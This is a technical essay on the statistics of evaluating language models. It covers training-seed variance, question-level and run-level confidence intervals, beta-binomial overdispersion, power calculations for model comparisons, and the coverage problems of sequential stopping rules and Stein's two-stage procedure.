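A training seed sets a model's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. Five models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can give a valid t interval for the recipe's mean score. But a company usually deploys only one of those models, and its long-run score can differ from that mean. If the recipe's models average 70 with a standard deviation of 2, the deployed one may well have a long-run score of 67, which only repeated runs of that model can show.

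The reverse mistake is to run one trained model five times and then claim that a new training method is better. To predict the score of one more model trained with the same recipe, the evaluator needs a prediction interval computed from the scores of several trained models. For five models, that interval is the mean plus or minus 3.04s.

### How much do training runs differ?

Concern about random variation between runs began with smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) cites fine-tuning studies from 2020 and 2021 in which slight changes in random conditions substantially changed the results. For *ScandEval*, Nielsen (2023) fine-tuned each model ten times and scored each version on a fresh bootstrap resample of the test questions, to try to capture noise from both the fine-tuning and the choice of questions. But all ten resamples came from the same test set, and more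 repeats would keep narrowing the interval without adding any new questions.

Recent papers report anything from almost no variation between training seeds to a great deal. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, which gives a t interval of 54.3 ± 0.6. Averaging over tasks helped keep this interval narrow, since the new method's apparent benefit on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and substantial differences even when the data order was the same.

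Holding one source of randomness fixed may barely reduce the spread between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have combined to 0.0105. Each estimate comes from five models and could be off by a third, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

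Scores can still vary widely with the fine-tuning seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only this seed, with the same questions and greedy decoding. Scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports an accuracy variance of 18.22 over five seeds on one language task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

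Larger models may vary less between training seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. None of these experiments shows how much a current frontier model would change if its developer retrained it.

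#### Failed and two-peaked training runs

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent, but two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked suddenly. Even with ordinary seeds, the models' agreement on individual answers to two science benchmarks was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

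Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a clearer split. They took a trained model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and another scored 25% or more. With over 20% MMLU, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or above. A model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no split at 10% MMLU, but did at lower percentages.

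If half the models trained with a recipe score 0% and the other half score 30%, the recipe's mean score is 15%, which no model scores. Five seeds would all produce models from the same group 6% of the time, and the interval would then be narrow and exclude 15%. Even when the interval contains 15%, a developer would learn more from the failure rate and the average score of the successful models. Separating the two groups takes many more than five training runs.

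### What n should count

What n counts depends on which mean score the interval is meant to estimate. If it is the mean over all possible runs of this model with this prompt, n counts runs. If it is the mean over all prompts on this list, n counts prompts, and the evaluator first averages the runs on each prompt. If it is the mean over all models that this recipe could produce, n counts trained models, and all the runs of one model contribute to a single observation.

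If the description of the target names two factors, such as prompts and trained models, the simplest design draws a new prompt and a new model for each score. Crossing four prompts with five trained models gives 20 scores, but each score shares its prompt with four others and its model with three others, so none of 20, 5 or 4 is the right n for an ordinary t interval. If the evaluator picked the prompts or models by hand, they belong in the description of the target, with a score reported for each.

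## What do the results on single questions add?

Like prompts, a benchmark's questions can be a fixed list or a sample from a larger population. Run scores alone provide information only about the questions used. An evaluator who keeps the result for every question in every run can also estimate how much the score would change with different questions and check whether the run scores vary as much as expected.

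### The same questions or new ones

Suppose the q questions are a random sample from a large population of similar ones. Let b² be the variance of p_i across that population, and w the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The mean score over n runs then varies around the population's mean score with

variance = (b² + w/n) / q

The b² term comes from sampling questions and the w/n term from sampling answers. Extra runs shrink only w/n, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out. If the questions are fixed, b² drops out and the variance is w/(nq), which equals the σ²/n of the earlier sections. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the population of questions.

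Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which p_i is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so b² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this limit. If greedy decoding rounds every p_i to 0 or 1, as it does for true-or-false questions with single-token answers, w falls to zero in Miller's example, but b² triples to 1/4. The variance of a single run's score stays the same, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. For right-or-wrong marks, b² + w always equals the binomial variance of a single mark, so a change that doesn't affect the average score can only move variance from one term to the other.

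#### How much repetition helped on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for 16 models, using five runs on each of 99 programming problems. For the median model, five runs narrow the interval for new problems by about 11% compared with a single run, and unlimited runs would narrow it by only 14%. The reduction from unlimited runs ranged from 2% to 23% across models. The medians exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent.

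Repetition helped so little because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and caution that repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

A tempting shortcut is to pool all 99 × 5 = 495 answers and treat them as independent. This gives the wrong interval for both targets. For new problems, it is too narrow by a factor of about two, because five answers to one problem provide much less information than answers to five problems. For the same 99 problems, it is too wide by a factor of about two, because it treats lasting differences in difficulty as chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 datasets that resembled the results of one model, Qwen-Plus:

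| Nominal 95% interval | Full width, points | Coverage for these 99 problems | Coverage for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 8.4 | 100% | 67% |
| Problems resampled, then runs within them | 17.3 | 100% | 96% |
| Problems held fixed | 4.1 | 94% | 35% |

With the resampling method, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the 16-model leaderboard were too close to separate.

Even the wide interval assumes that the problems are a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on a public website, so the "new problems" belong to a population that nobody has defined exactly.

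#### Comparing two models

Repeated runs can help much more when comparing two models. If the same questions are hard for both models, the difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, and the remaining noise comes mostly from answer sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on MATH500 with about 1,000 answers per question. The standard error from question sampling was typically less than half that from answer sampling. The ratio was about one sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, five runs instead of one would narrow the interval for the difference by 53%.

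Comparing two models task by task narrows the interval less when their task scores are less similar. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times each on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software tasks with partial credit. The top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 67.3% and 63.7%, and their task scores had a correlation of only 0.42. Treating the tasks as a sample and comparing the models task by task gives a 95% interval of −1.4 to +9.7 points for the difference. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval from about ±5.5 to ±7.2 points.

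The conclusion also depends on whether the comparison is limited to these 100 tasks or extends to new ones. A t interval based on the published run-to-run figures gives a difference of about 3.6 ± 3 points on these tasks, so Opus 5.5 probably has the higher long-run mean on them. It remains unclear which model would do better on a new set of tasks.

### When the t interval runs over questions

Most published advice on error bars for benchmarks concerns the second target, and n in its formulas is usually the number of questions. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each question, then calculating a standard error from the q averages. The t formula for those averages has q − 1 degrees of freedom, so with 100 questions the critical value is 1.98 and Student's correction for an unknown σ hardly matters. The shape of the distribution matters more, because marks of 0 and 1 can be very lopsided.

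*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measured the effect by simulating single runs with 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%. The average coverage of a 95% t interval over questions was 72% with 15 questions, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. In samples from real benchmark results, average coverage rose from 86% with 15 questions to 95% with 100. Coverage was lowest for extreme pass rates. If a model passes 2% of questions, a sample of 15 contains no passes 74% of the time, and the interval then has zero width.

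The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that has some width even when every answer is wrong, had average coverage of about 95% or 96% at every size. For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends using t on a transformed scale. It stayed at about 95% coverage, while ordinary t had 88% coverage with 15 questions. These simulations used one run per question. Arawjo's software also offers intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

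Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) had already advised against normal-theory intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Wang comments that at 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support Wang's comment for averages of five runs. In those simulations, a normal interval over 99 problem averages had coverage of 93% to 95%.

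The standard error is larger when questions are related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The passage or the original maths problem is therefore the right unit for estimating how a model would score on new passages or problems.

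### A better estimate for fixed questions

The earlier sections estimated the run-to-run standard deviation for a fixed question set from n run scores. Five runs give four degrees of freedom, however many questions there are. The marks on single questions contain much more information about this standard deviation.

Let p̂_i be the share of the n runs in which the model got question i right. The obvious estimate of p_i(1 − p_i) is p̂_i(1 − p̂_i), but it is too small on average. Since the average of p̂_i² is p_i² + p_i(1 − p_i)/n,

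average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) = p_i(1 − p_i) × (n − 1)/n

Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias. The question-level estimate of the variance of a run score is therefore

σ̂² = [n/(n − 1)] × Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) / q²

and an approximate 95% interval for the long-run mean on these questions is x̄ ± 1.96σ̂/√n. With partial credit, the evaluator replaces each term of the corrected sum with the sample variance of the n scores on that question.

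Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and 80 of them get the same mark in all five runs. Of the other 20, ten are answered correctly in one or four runs, which gives p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) = 0.16 for each, and ten in two or three runs, which gives 0.24 for each. The sum is 4.0, and multiplying by 5/4 gives 5.0. So σ̂ is √5/100, or 2.24 points. The standard error of the mean is 1.0 point, and the interval is ±2.0 points.

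The correction matters because adding questions doesn't reduce the bias. For GLM-5.1 on *AgentLens*, the correction raises σ from the 5.7 points given by the pass rates to 6.3. The bias can be much worse in an estimate that subtracts one variance from another. Wang estimated the question-sampling variance of a difference between models from five answers per question, and without the correction the error was still about 70% with 2,000 questions.

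#### How much more precise is it?

The variance of five normally distributed run scores is typically off by 71% as an estimate of σ². If the 20 undecided questions in the example each have p_i = 0.5, the question-level estimate is typically off by 7%. If the same σ comes from 56 questions with p_i = 0.9, it is typically off by about 17%. Wang notes more generally that the variance of the run totals is correct on average but less precise than the question-level estimate, because it does not use the fact that answers to different questions are independent.

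Since σ̂ is close to σ, the multiplier can be close to 1.96 instead of Student's 2.776. With five runs, the t interval in the example would average ±2.6 points, compared with ±2.0 for the question-level interval, and its width would vary a lot between experiments. With two runs, the t interval is on average five times as wide as the question-level one. The two-run estimate is also easy to calculate by hand, because the corrected sum is half the number of questions whose mark changed. If 20 of 200 marks change, σ̂ is √10/200, or 1.6 points.

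The normal multiplier is too small when very few questions have results that vary between runs. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the interval for fixed problems had coverage of 94% for data like Qwen-Plus's but 91% for data like Qwen-Turbo's, where the variance in the number of passes was only about 1.1. A bootstrap that kept the problems fixed and resampled the runs had lower coverage, 90% and 86% respectively, because it omits the factor n/(n − 1).

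All these gains depend on the answers within a run being independent of one another. The t interval for run scores doesn't need this assumption.

### Run scores that agree too closely

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows how question-level figures can correct a misleading run-level figure. Its intervals for new tasks range from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, while its run-to-run intervals, which use 1.96 in place of t, range from ±0.4 to ±1.9. The ±0.4 interval, for Claude Fable 5.1, implies that the model's five run scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 × √5/1.96 = 0.46 points.

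On single tasks, however, Fable 5.1 was the least consistent of the seven models. Its scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. If tasks are independent, averaging over 100 of them divides a typical standard deviation by √100, so σ should be at least 1.7 points. This is a minimum because the exact formula uses the average of the squared standard deviations, which is never smaller than the square of their average.

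| Model | s implied by the run-to-run interval | Minimum σ implied by single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that Fable 5.1's variability averages out across tasks. Averaging accounts for the fall from 16.9 to 1.7, but not for the further fall to 0.46. If σ is 1.7 and s is 0.46, then 4s²/σ² is 0.29, and a chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom is that small about 1% of the time. But Fable 5.1 stands out only because it had the smallest value of seven models. The chance that at least one of seven would show such close agreement is between 6% and 7%, which is a fairer figure to use.

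Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation. The score could be truly that stable only if good results on some tasks went with bad results on others in the same run. That could happen if the tasks shared a budget, but here each attempt had its own container and step limit.

The question-level interval for Fable 5.1 is at least ±1.5 points, nearly four times as wide as the published ±0.4 and more than twice as wide as a Student's t interval would be. At ±1.5, the interval for new tasks is 2.5 times as wide as the run-to-run interval, similar to the ratio for the other six models.

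For the other models, s is above the minimum, but that isn't evidence of dependence. GPT-6 Astra could score consistently on most tasks and vary widely on a few, which would give it a low average deviation but a true σ well above 0.7. Publishing the average of the squared deviations would have settled this.

### Run scores that vary too much

The opposite pattern appears in the 23 LiveMCPBench runs by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which averaged 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With 95 independent tasks marked pass or fail, σ can't exceed the binomial value:

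√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

A sample standard deviation can exceed σ by chance. Here (n − 1)s²/σ² is 22 × 5.4²/4.7², or about 29, and a chi-square variable with 22 degrees of freedom is at least that large about 15% of the time. The excess is therefore only weak evidence of dependence.

The evidence would be stronger if the model almost always passed or almost always failed many of the tasks, as is usually the case. If the true variance were half the binomial maximum, σ would be 3.3 points, and the chance of observing a standard deviation of 5.4 points or more would be less than one in 10,000. Pass rates for each task over the 23 runs would show whether many tasks are like this, but the published figures only summarize the run scores.

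Generating new marking criteria in every run can make more tasks undecided, but if the criteria for each task are independent, it can't raise σ above 4.7 points. A larger σ would require something that affects many tasks in the same run, such as a tool server that is down for an hour.

#### Why run totals allow for this

The variance of the number of right answers in a run has two parts:

variance of the total = Σ (variance of each mark) + Σ (covariance of each pair of marks, in both orders)

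The question-level estimate includes only the variances of the individual questions. The variance of the run totals also includes the covariances between questions, whatever their cause. For example, an hour of server trouble lowers only one run's total, so it increases s and widens the t interval.

Very small covariances between marks can matter because there are so many pairs of questions. In the example with 100 questions and a σ̂ of 2.24 points, suppose that conditions during each run also shift its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The true σ is then 3 points, and the question-level interval has 86% coverage instead of 95%. But the average covariance between two marks is only 0.8% of the average variance of a mark, which is too small to notice by looking at a pair of questions.

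Comparing s² with σ̂² is a useful check, as the two examples show, but with few runs it often misses real differences. With five runs, a one-sided 5% test would detect this 2-point shift only 26% of the time. Neither estimate helps if the runs depend on each other, for example because every run reuses the same stored answers.

A cautious option is to calculate both intervals and report the wider one. Both are centred on x̄, so the wider one has at least the coverage of whichever method is valid. With five independent runs, the question-level interval is wider about a quarter of the time, typically when the run scores happen to agree closely, as Fable 5.1's did.

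An evaluator who knows which questions could affect each other can also group those questions together. Suppose an agent answers the 100 questions in ten separate conversations of ten questions each. Answers within a conversation may depend on each other even if the conversations are independent. The evaluator totals the marks in each conversation, calculates the variance of each total over the five runs, and adds up the ten variances. Dividing the sum by q² gives the variance of a run score. If the conversations vary about equally, the estimate has 40 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.02. The question-level and run-level methods are the extreme cases, with one question per group and all the questions in one group, respectively.

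### More variation than a binomial model allows

Overdispersion means that counts vary more than a binomial distribution would predict. The usual model for it is the beta-binomial, which draws a success probability for each question from a beta distribution and then draws n independent answers with that probability. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. The average probability is α/(α + β). If both parameters are well below 1, most questions have probabilities close to 0 or 1.

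Zhou and colleagues fitted this model to each of their 16 models. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of the time, α was 0.17 and β was 0.11. The probability of passing a problem in all five runs is then

(0.17/0.28) × (1.17/1.28) × (2.17/2.28) × (3.17/3.28) × (4.17/4.28) = 50%

GPT-4.1 actually passed 47.5% of the problems every time. If every problem had the same 59.6% chance, the figure would be 7.5%.

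The number of passes per problem is overdispersed here, which makes the run score more stable because the overdispersion comes from settled problems. GPT-4.1's σ on the 99 problems is about 2.3 points, compared with 4.9 under a binomial model. In LiveMCPBench, the run totals may be overdispersed, which would make the score less stable. An evaluator who reports overdispersion should therefore say which counts are overdispersed.

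The fitted distribution also helps to predict reliability over many attempts. A model that passes a question five times out of five won't necessarily pass it 60 times out of 60, but a calculation based only on its observed pass rate would put the chance at 100%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead fits a mixture of beta distributions to all the questions together. With ten trials per question, this reduced the average error in the predicted chance of 60 straight successes from 12.0 to 4.9 points. The method assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent once its success probability is known. The observed rates sometimes gave better predictions when the number of attempts being predicted was no larger than the number the evaluator had made.

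Other researchers combine the beta-binomial with a Rasch model, which sets the log-odds of success equal to an agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek add one parameter for overdispersion, which markedly improved the fit on the maths contest AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The ranking of agents barely changed, but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found that the beta-binomial version predicted results much better than the binomial one. It concludes that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

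This correlation can arise even if every attempt is independent. If an agent is unusually good at finding one type of vulnerability, its repeated attempts on that type will agree more often than you would expect from its general ability and the task's difficulty. The question-level variance estimate allows for this because it gives each question its own p_i. To find out whether something affected whole runs, an evaluator has to check whether different tasks tend to fail in the same run.

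### An interval from disagreements

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which avoids the independence assumption by changing the target. It estimates the average result of a fixed plan, such as five runs of each of 880 coding tasks, without carrying out all 4,400 runs. The evaluator does one randomly chosen run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, then counts how often the two runs of a task disagree. If few disagree, the missing runs probably match the observed ones.

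The guarantee comes from the random choice of runs, so it holds even if the results depend on one another. In the simplest version of the method, the 95% interval is ±1.0 point if none of the 220 pairs disagree and ±2.6 points if 20 do. Without any second runs, the guaranteed interval would be ±4.6 points. Cheng and colleagues tested a refined version on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. For 15 of 16 model configurations, its intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing the same number of runs at random from the whole plan. The median reduction was 30.6%.

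The guarantee covers only the planned runs. If a slow server would have lowered the scores on all five runs of every task, the interval correctly describes those low scores but may not contain the long-run mean.

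## How many runs are enough, and when may one stop?

Choosing a number of runs requires a value for the run-to-run standard deviation σ, which a few runs estimate poorly. If the scores are normal, the relative standard error of the sample standard deviation s is about 1/√(2(n − 1)). This is 26.7% for eight runs and 35% for five, and reducing it to 10% takes 51 runs. Roig publishes this relative error beside KAMI's t intervals as a caution against reading too much into differences in stability between models.

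The chi-square quantity V = (n − 1)s²/σ² gives an interval for σ itself. With five runs, V lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of experiments, which rearranges to

0.60s < σ < 2.87s

With three runs, the range for σ is 0.52s to 6.28s, and with ten it is 0.69s to 1.83s. The range extends much further above s than below it because s is more likely to be far too small than far too large. With five runs, s is about 30 times as likely to be less than half of σ as to be more than twice σ. If two models have five runs each, one model's s must be more than three times the other's for a 5% test to show that their spreads differ.

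### Planning for a given width

Suppose the evaluator wants a t interval with half-width h. Setting t*σ/√n equal to h and solving for n gives

n = (t*σ/h)²

The critical value t* depends on n, so the evaluator has to try a value of n and correct it. With σ = 1.5 points and h = 1 point, starting from t* = 1.96 gives 8.6, or nine runs. For nine runs t* is 2.306, which gives 12.0. For twelve runs it is 2.201, which gives 10.9. For eleven it is 2.228, which gives 11.2, so eleven runs are just too few and the evaluator needs twelve.

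Twelve runs give about a 64% chance that the interval's half-width is at most one point, and sixteen runs give just over 90%. Neither guarantees it, because the half-width depends on the sample standard deviation s, which varies from one set of runs to the next.

The value of σ is usually a larger source of error. If the 1.5 points was estimated from five runs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 points, and the same formula would give between 6 and 74 runs. Extra runs also narrow the interval only for these questions, because repeating them can show only a limited amount about new ones.

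### Comparing two models

Many evaluations are meant to show whether one model beats another. If the runs of the two models are independent, the variances of the two means add up, so the standard error of the difference x̄ − ȳ is

√(s_x²/n_x + s_y²/n_y)

This ratio of difference to standard error doesn't follow Student's t exactly, because the two unknown standard deviations no longer cancel. B. L. Welch's approximation, published in 1947, uses a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the data. Writing a = s_x²/n_x and b = s_y²/n_y, they are

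(a + b)² / (a²/(n_x − 1) + b²/(n_y − 1))

The result always lies between the smaller of n_x − 1 and n_y − 1 and their sum.

The five scores from the earlier worked example have a mean of 70.8 and a standard error of 0.4. A new model scores 71.1, 72.1, 72.6, 73.1 and 74.1, with a mean of 72.6 and a standard error of 0.5. The difference is 1.8 points, with a standard error of √(0.16 + 0.25) = 0.64. Welch's formula gives 7.6 degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 2.33, so the 95% interval for the improvement is 1.8 ± 1.5, or 0.3 to 3.3 points.

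Someone who looked only at the separate intervals would probably have missed this, because they run from 69.7 to 71.9 and from 71.2 to 74.0 and so overlap by 0.7 points. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two half-widths, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. According to *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008), 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, and they can overlap by about a quarter of one interval's full width before p reaches 0.05.

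The fewer the runs, the more two models' intervals can overlap while the difference between their means is still significant. With five runs each and equal spreads, p reaches 0.05 when the overlap is about 40% of either interval's width. With three runs each, the difference can be significant even when one model's mean lies inside the other's interval.

An older method pools the two standard deviations, which assumes that they estimate the same σ. Minitab, a statistics software company, warns in a technical paper that this assumption is critical when the sample sizes differ markedly. The company also advises against testing for equal variances first, since some of those tests are sensitive to non-normal data and others have little power. If a KAMI model with three runs had twice the σ of one with eight, a pooled 95% interval would cover the true difference only about 85% of the time.

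### A table of required runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* offers a table of the runs needed to detect an improvement on SWE-bench Verified. It uses the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from its experiments: 0.7, 1.5 and 1.8 points. The formula for the number of runs per agent is

n = 2((1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true improvement. The 1.96 is the normal critical value for a 5% test, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the improvement. At σ = 1.5, a gain of two points takes nine runs per agent and a gain of one point takes 36. Raising the power to 95% takes the nine runs to 15.

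The formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs needs a higher threshold, and a much higher one when n is small. According to the table, two runs per agent are enough to detect a five-point gain at σ = 1.5. The expected test statistic is then 5/1.5 = 3.3, which is above the known-σ threshold of 1.96. But four runs in two groups leave only two degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 4.30 and lowers the power from 80% to 45%.

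Recalculating some of the entries with the two-sample t-test gives:

| True gain | σ | Published runs per agent | Power with t | Runs needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 | 36 | just under 80% | 37 |
| 2 points | 1.5 | 9 | 76% | 10 |
| 2 points | 0.7 | 2 | 36% | 4 |
| 5 points | 1.8 | 3 | 72% | 4 |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 2 | 45% | 3 |
| 10 points | 1.5 | 1 | none | 2 |

The large entries are nearly right, and adding one or two runs corrects the small ones. These figures assume that both groups of runs have the same standard deviation and use a pooled estimate of it. Welch's method does somewhat worse with two runs in each group, because it has fewer than two degrees of freedom unless the two sample standard deviations are equal.

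The table's entries of one run are the most misleading, because a single run per agent provides no estimate of spread. They make sense only for an evaluator who knows σ from earlier runs of the same systems. The columns for stricter tests also list too few runs when σ is unknown. For a five-point gain at p < 0.001, the table gives four runs per agent, but the expected statistic is then 4.7, below the t threshold of 5.96.

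Uncertainty about σ affects the number of runs needed more than the choice between the normal and t distributions does. If an evaluator estimates σ as 1.5 points from ten runs, the 95% range for σ is 1.0 to 2.7 points. Detecting a two-point gain could then take from 5 to 30 runs per agent, according to the published formula.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Evaluators don't know σ in advance, so they may want to keep adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding repeats step by step until the prediction interval is narrower than some threshold, perhaps one percentage point. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, turns the idea into an algorithm for evaluating software-engineering models. The evaluator does a minimum number of runs, computes a confidence interval, and adds one run at a time until the interval is no wider than a target or the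 token budget runs out.

An interval can be narrow because the mean is precise or because the sample standard deviation s happens to be too small. Someone who adds runs until the interval is narrow will therefore sometimes stop only because s is too small.

Suppose again that σ is 1.5 points and the target half-width is one point. The evaluator starts with three runs and adds two at a time until the t interval is narrow enough. To stop at three runs, s must be at most 0.40, about a quarter of σ. This happens in 7% of experiments, and the resulting intervals contain μ only 54% of the time. Each new run adds an independent squared normal draw to V, so one can calculate the probability of stopping at each later check in turn. The rule uses about 11 runs on average, and its intervals contain μ 91% of the time instead of the intended 95%, even though the scores are normal and independent.

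Singham and Schruben (2009), in *Analysis of Sequential Stopping Rules*, found the same pattern in computer simulation, with a 90% interval and a target half-width of 0.3σ. Reaching that target with a known σ takes about 30 observations. But a rule that starts checking after two observations stops at that first check about 5% of the time, because the two happen to be close together.

The stopping rule doesn't bias the mean if scores are normal. Singham and Schruben (2012), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules*, use a 1959 theorem by Herbert Robbins: if the rule stops after k observations, their mean has the same distribution as the mean of any k observations. This holds because x̄ and s are independent and the rule depends only on s. Coverage falls because one stops after too few runs and reports an interval that is too short for them.

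An evaluator can easily reduce the second cause by reporting the target half-width of ±1 point instead of the shorter one calculated at stopping. Coverage in the example is then 94.6%, but it can be lower for other targets. Singham and Schruben also assume that the evaluator reports the target half-width, and they find that the coverage of a nominal 95% rule can fall to about 90% at the worst choice of target. To ensure 95% coverage at any target, the evaluator would have to use 97.6% intervals when deciding whether to stop, or 95.8% intervals if checking only after every fifth observation.

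Singham and Schruben also tested data that break the assumptions. The required level was 99.8% for the strongly skewed exponential distribution and over 99.9% for observations with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. Skewness makes the problem worse because the mean and s are no longer independent. If an agent's tool occasionally fails, the runs without a failure have similar scores, so under this rule sampling tends to stop before a failure occurs, and the mean is then too high.

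#### Ties and minimum numbers of runs

On small benchmarks, the rule can stop with a zero-width interval because all the scores so far are equal. In the earlier example with three coin-flip questions, a rule that first checks after two runs stops there on a wrong value 31% of the time. Requiring at least five runs before the first check cuts the chance that all the scores are equal at that check to 1.5%.

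Ortin's algorithm lets the user choose the minimum number of runs, and his case study uses 30. He ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Qwen2.5-Coder model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, until each interval was at most one point wide in total. The runs stopped at the minimum of 30 for Gemini and at 67 for Qwen.

With that minimum, the algorithm is unlikely to stop much too early. Qwen's run-to-run standard deviation was about two points, and a t interval would meet the target at 30 runs only if s were about a third lower than that, which has a probability of roughly 0.3%. The case study's intervals should therefore have close to the stated coverage, as long as the runs are independent. The choice of method also matters little with this many runs. Welch's interval for the difference between the two models is 10.3 to 11.6 points, which matches the published bootstrap interval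 to one decimal place. With a minimum of three runs, the same algorithm would be unreliable. Ortin says that evaluators should report and assess the stopping rule and the coverage together.

### Choosing the number in advance

The simplest sound plan is to fix n before the first run, finish all n runs, and report the t interval however wide it is. The interval keeps its 95% coverage, but its width depends on how much the scores happen to vary. Weiss (1955) states in *On Confidence Intervals of Given Length for the Mean* that when the variance is unknown, no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee both the coverage and a chosen width.

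If the money runs out before the planned number of runs is complete, stopping early does not invalidate the t interval, provided the scores had no influence on the decision. Stopping because the first five runs agree well does invalidate it, since the decision then depends on the scores.

### Stein's two stages

Charles Stein showed in 1945 that two batches of runs are enough to guarantee both the width and the coverage. For a target half-width d, the procedure is:

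1. Do m pilot runs and calculate their standard deviation s_m.
2. Find the critical value t* for m − 1 degrees of freedom, and calculate (t*s_m/d)². Round it up to get the total number of runs N, or use N = m if m is larger.
3. Do the remaining N − m runs.
4. Report the mean of all N runs, plus or minus d.

The evaluator never recalculates the standard deviation. That may look wasteful, but it is what makes the proof work. The pilot determines N only through s_m, and s_m is independent of the pilot mean and of all the later runs. Once s_m is known, the mean of the N runs is therefore still normal, with mean μ and variance σ²/N. As Albers (1992), in *Asymptotic Expansions for Two-Stage Rank Tests*, puts Stein's result, the quantity

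√N(x̄_N − μ)/s_m

has a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Step 2 makes N large enough that t*s_m/√N is no more than d, so the interval x̄_N ± d contains μ at least 95% of the time.

In the worked example, five runs gave s = 0.894 and an interval of ±1.11. If the evaluator wanted ±1, then (2.776 × 0.894/1)² = 6.2, which rounds up to seven runs, so two more would be needed. For ±0.5, the total would be 25. The evaluator may also report the interval x̄_N ± t*s_m/√N, which has exactly 95% coverage and is slightly shorter. With seven runs it is ±0.94 instead of ±1.

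This method requires extra runs, particularly after a small pilot. When the target interval is narrow, the average total is (t*/1.96)² times the number needed if σ were known. That is about 2.0 times for a pilot of five runs and 1.3 times for a pilot of ten. For σ = 1.5 and d = 1, a pilot of five leads to about 18 runs in total on average.

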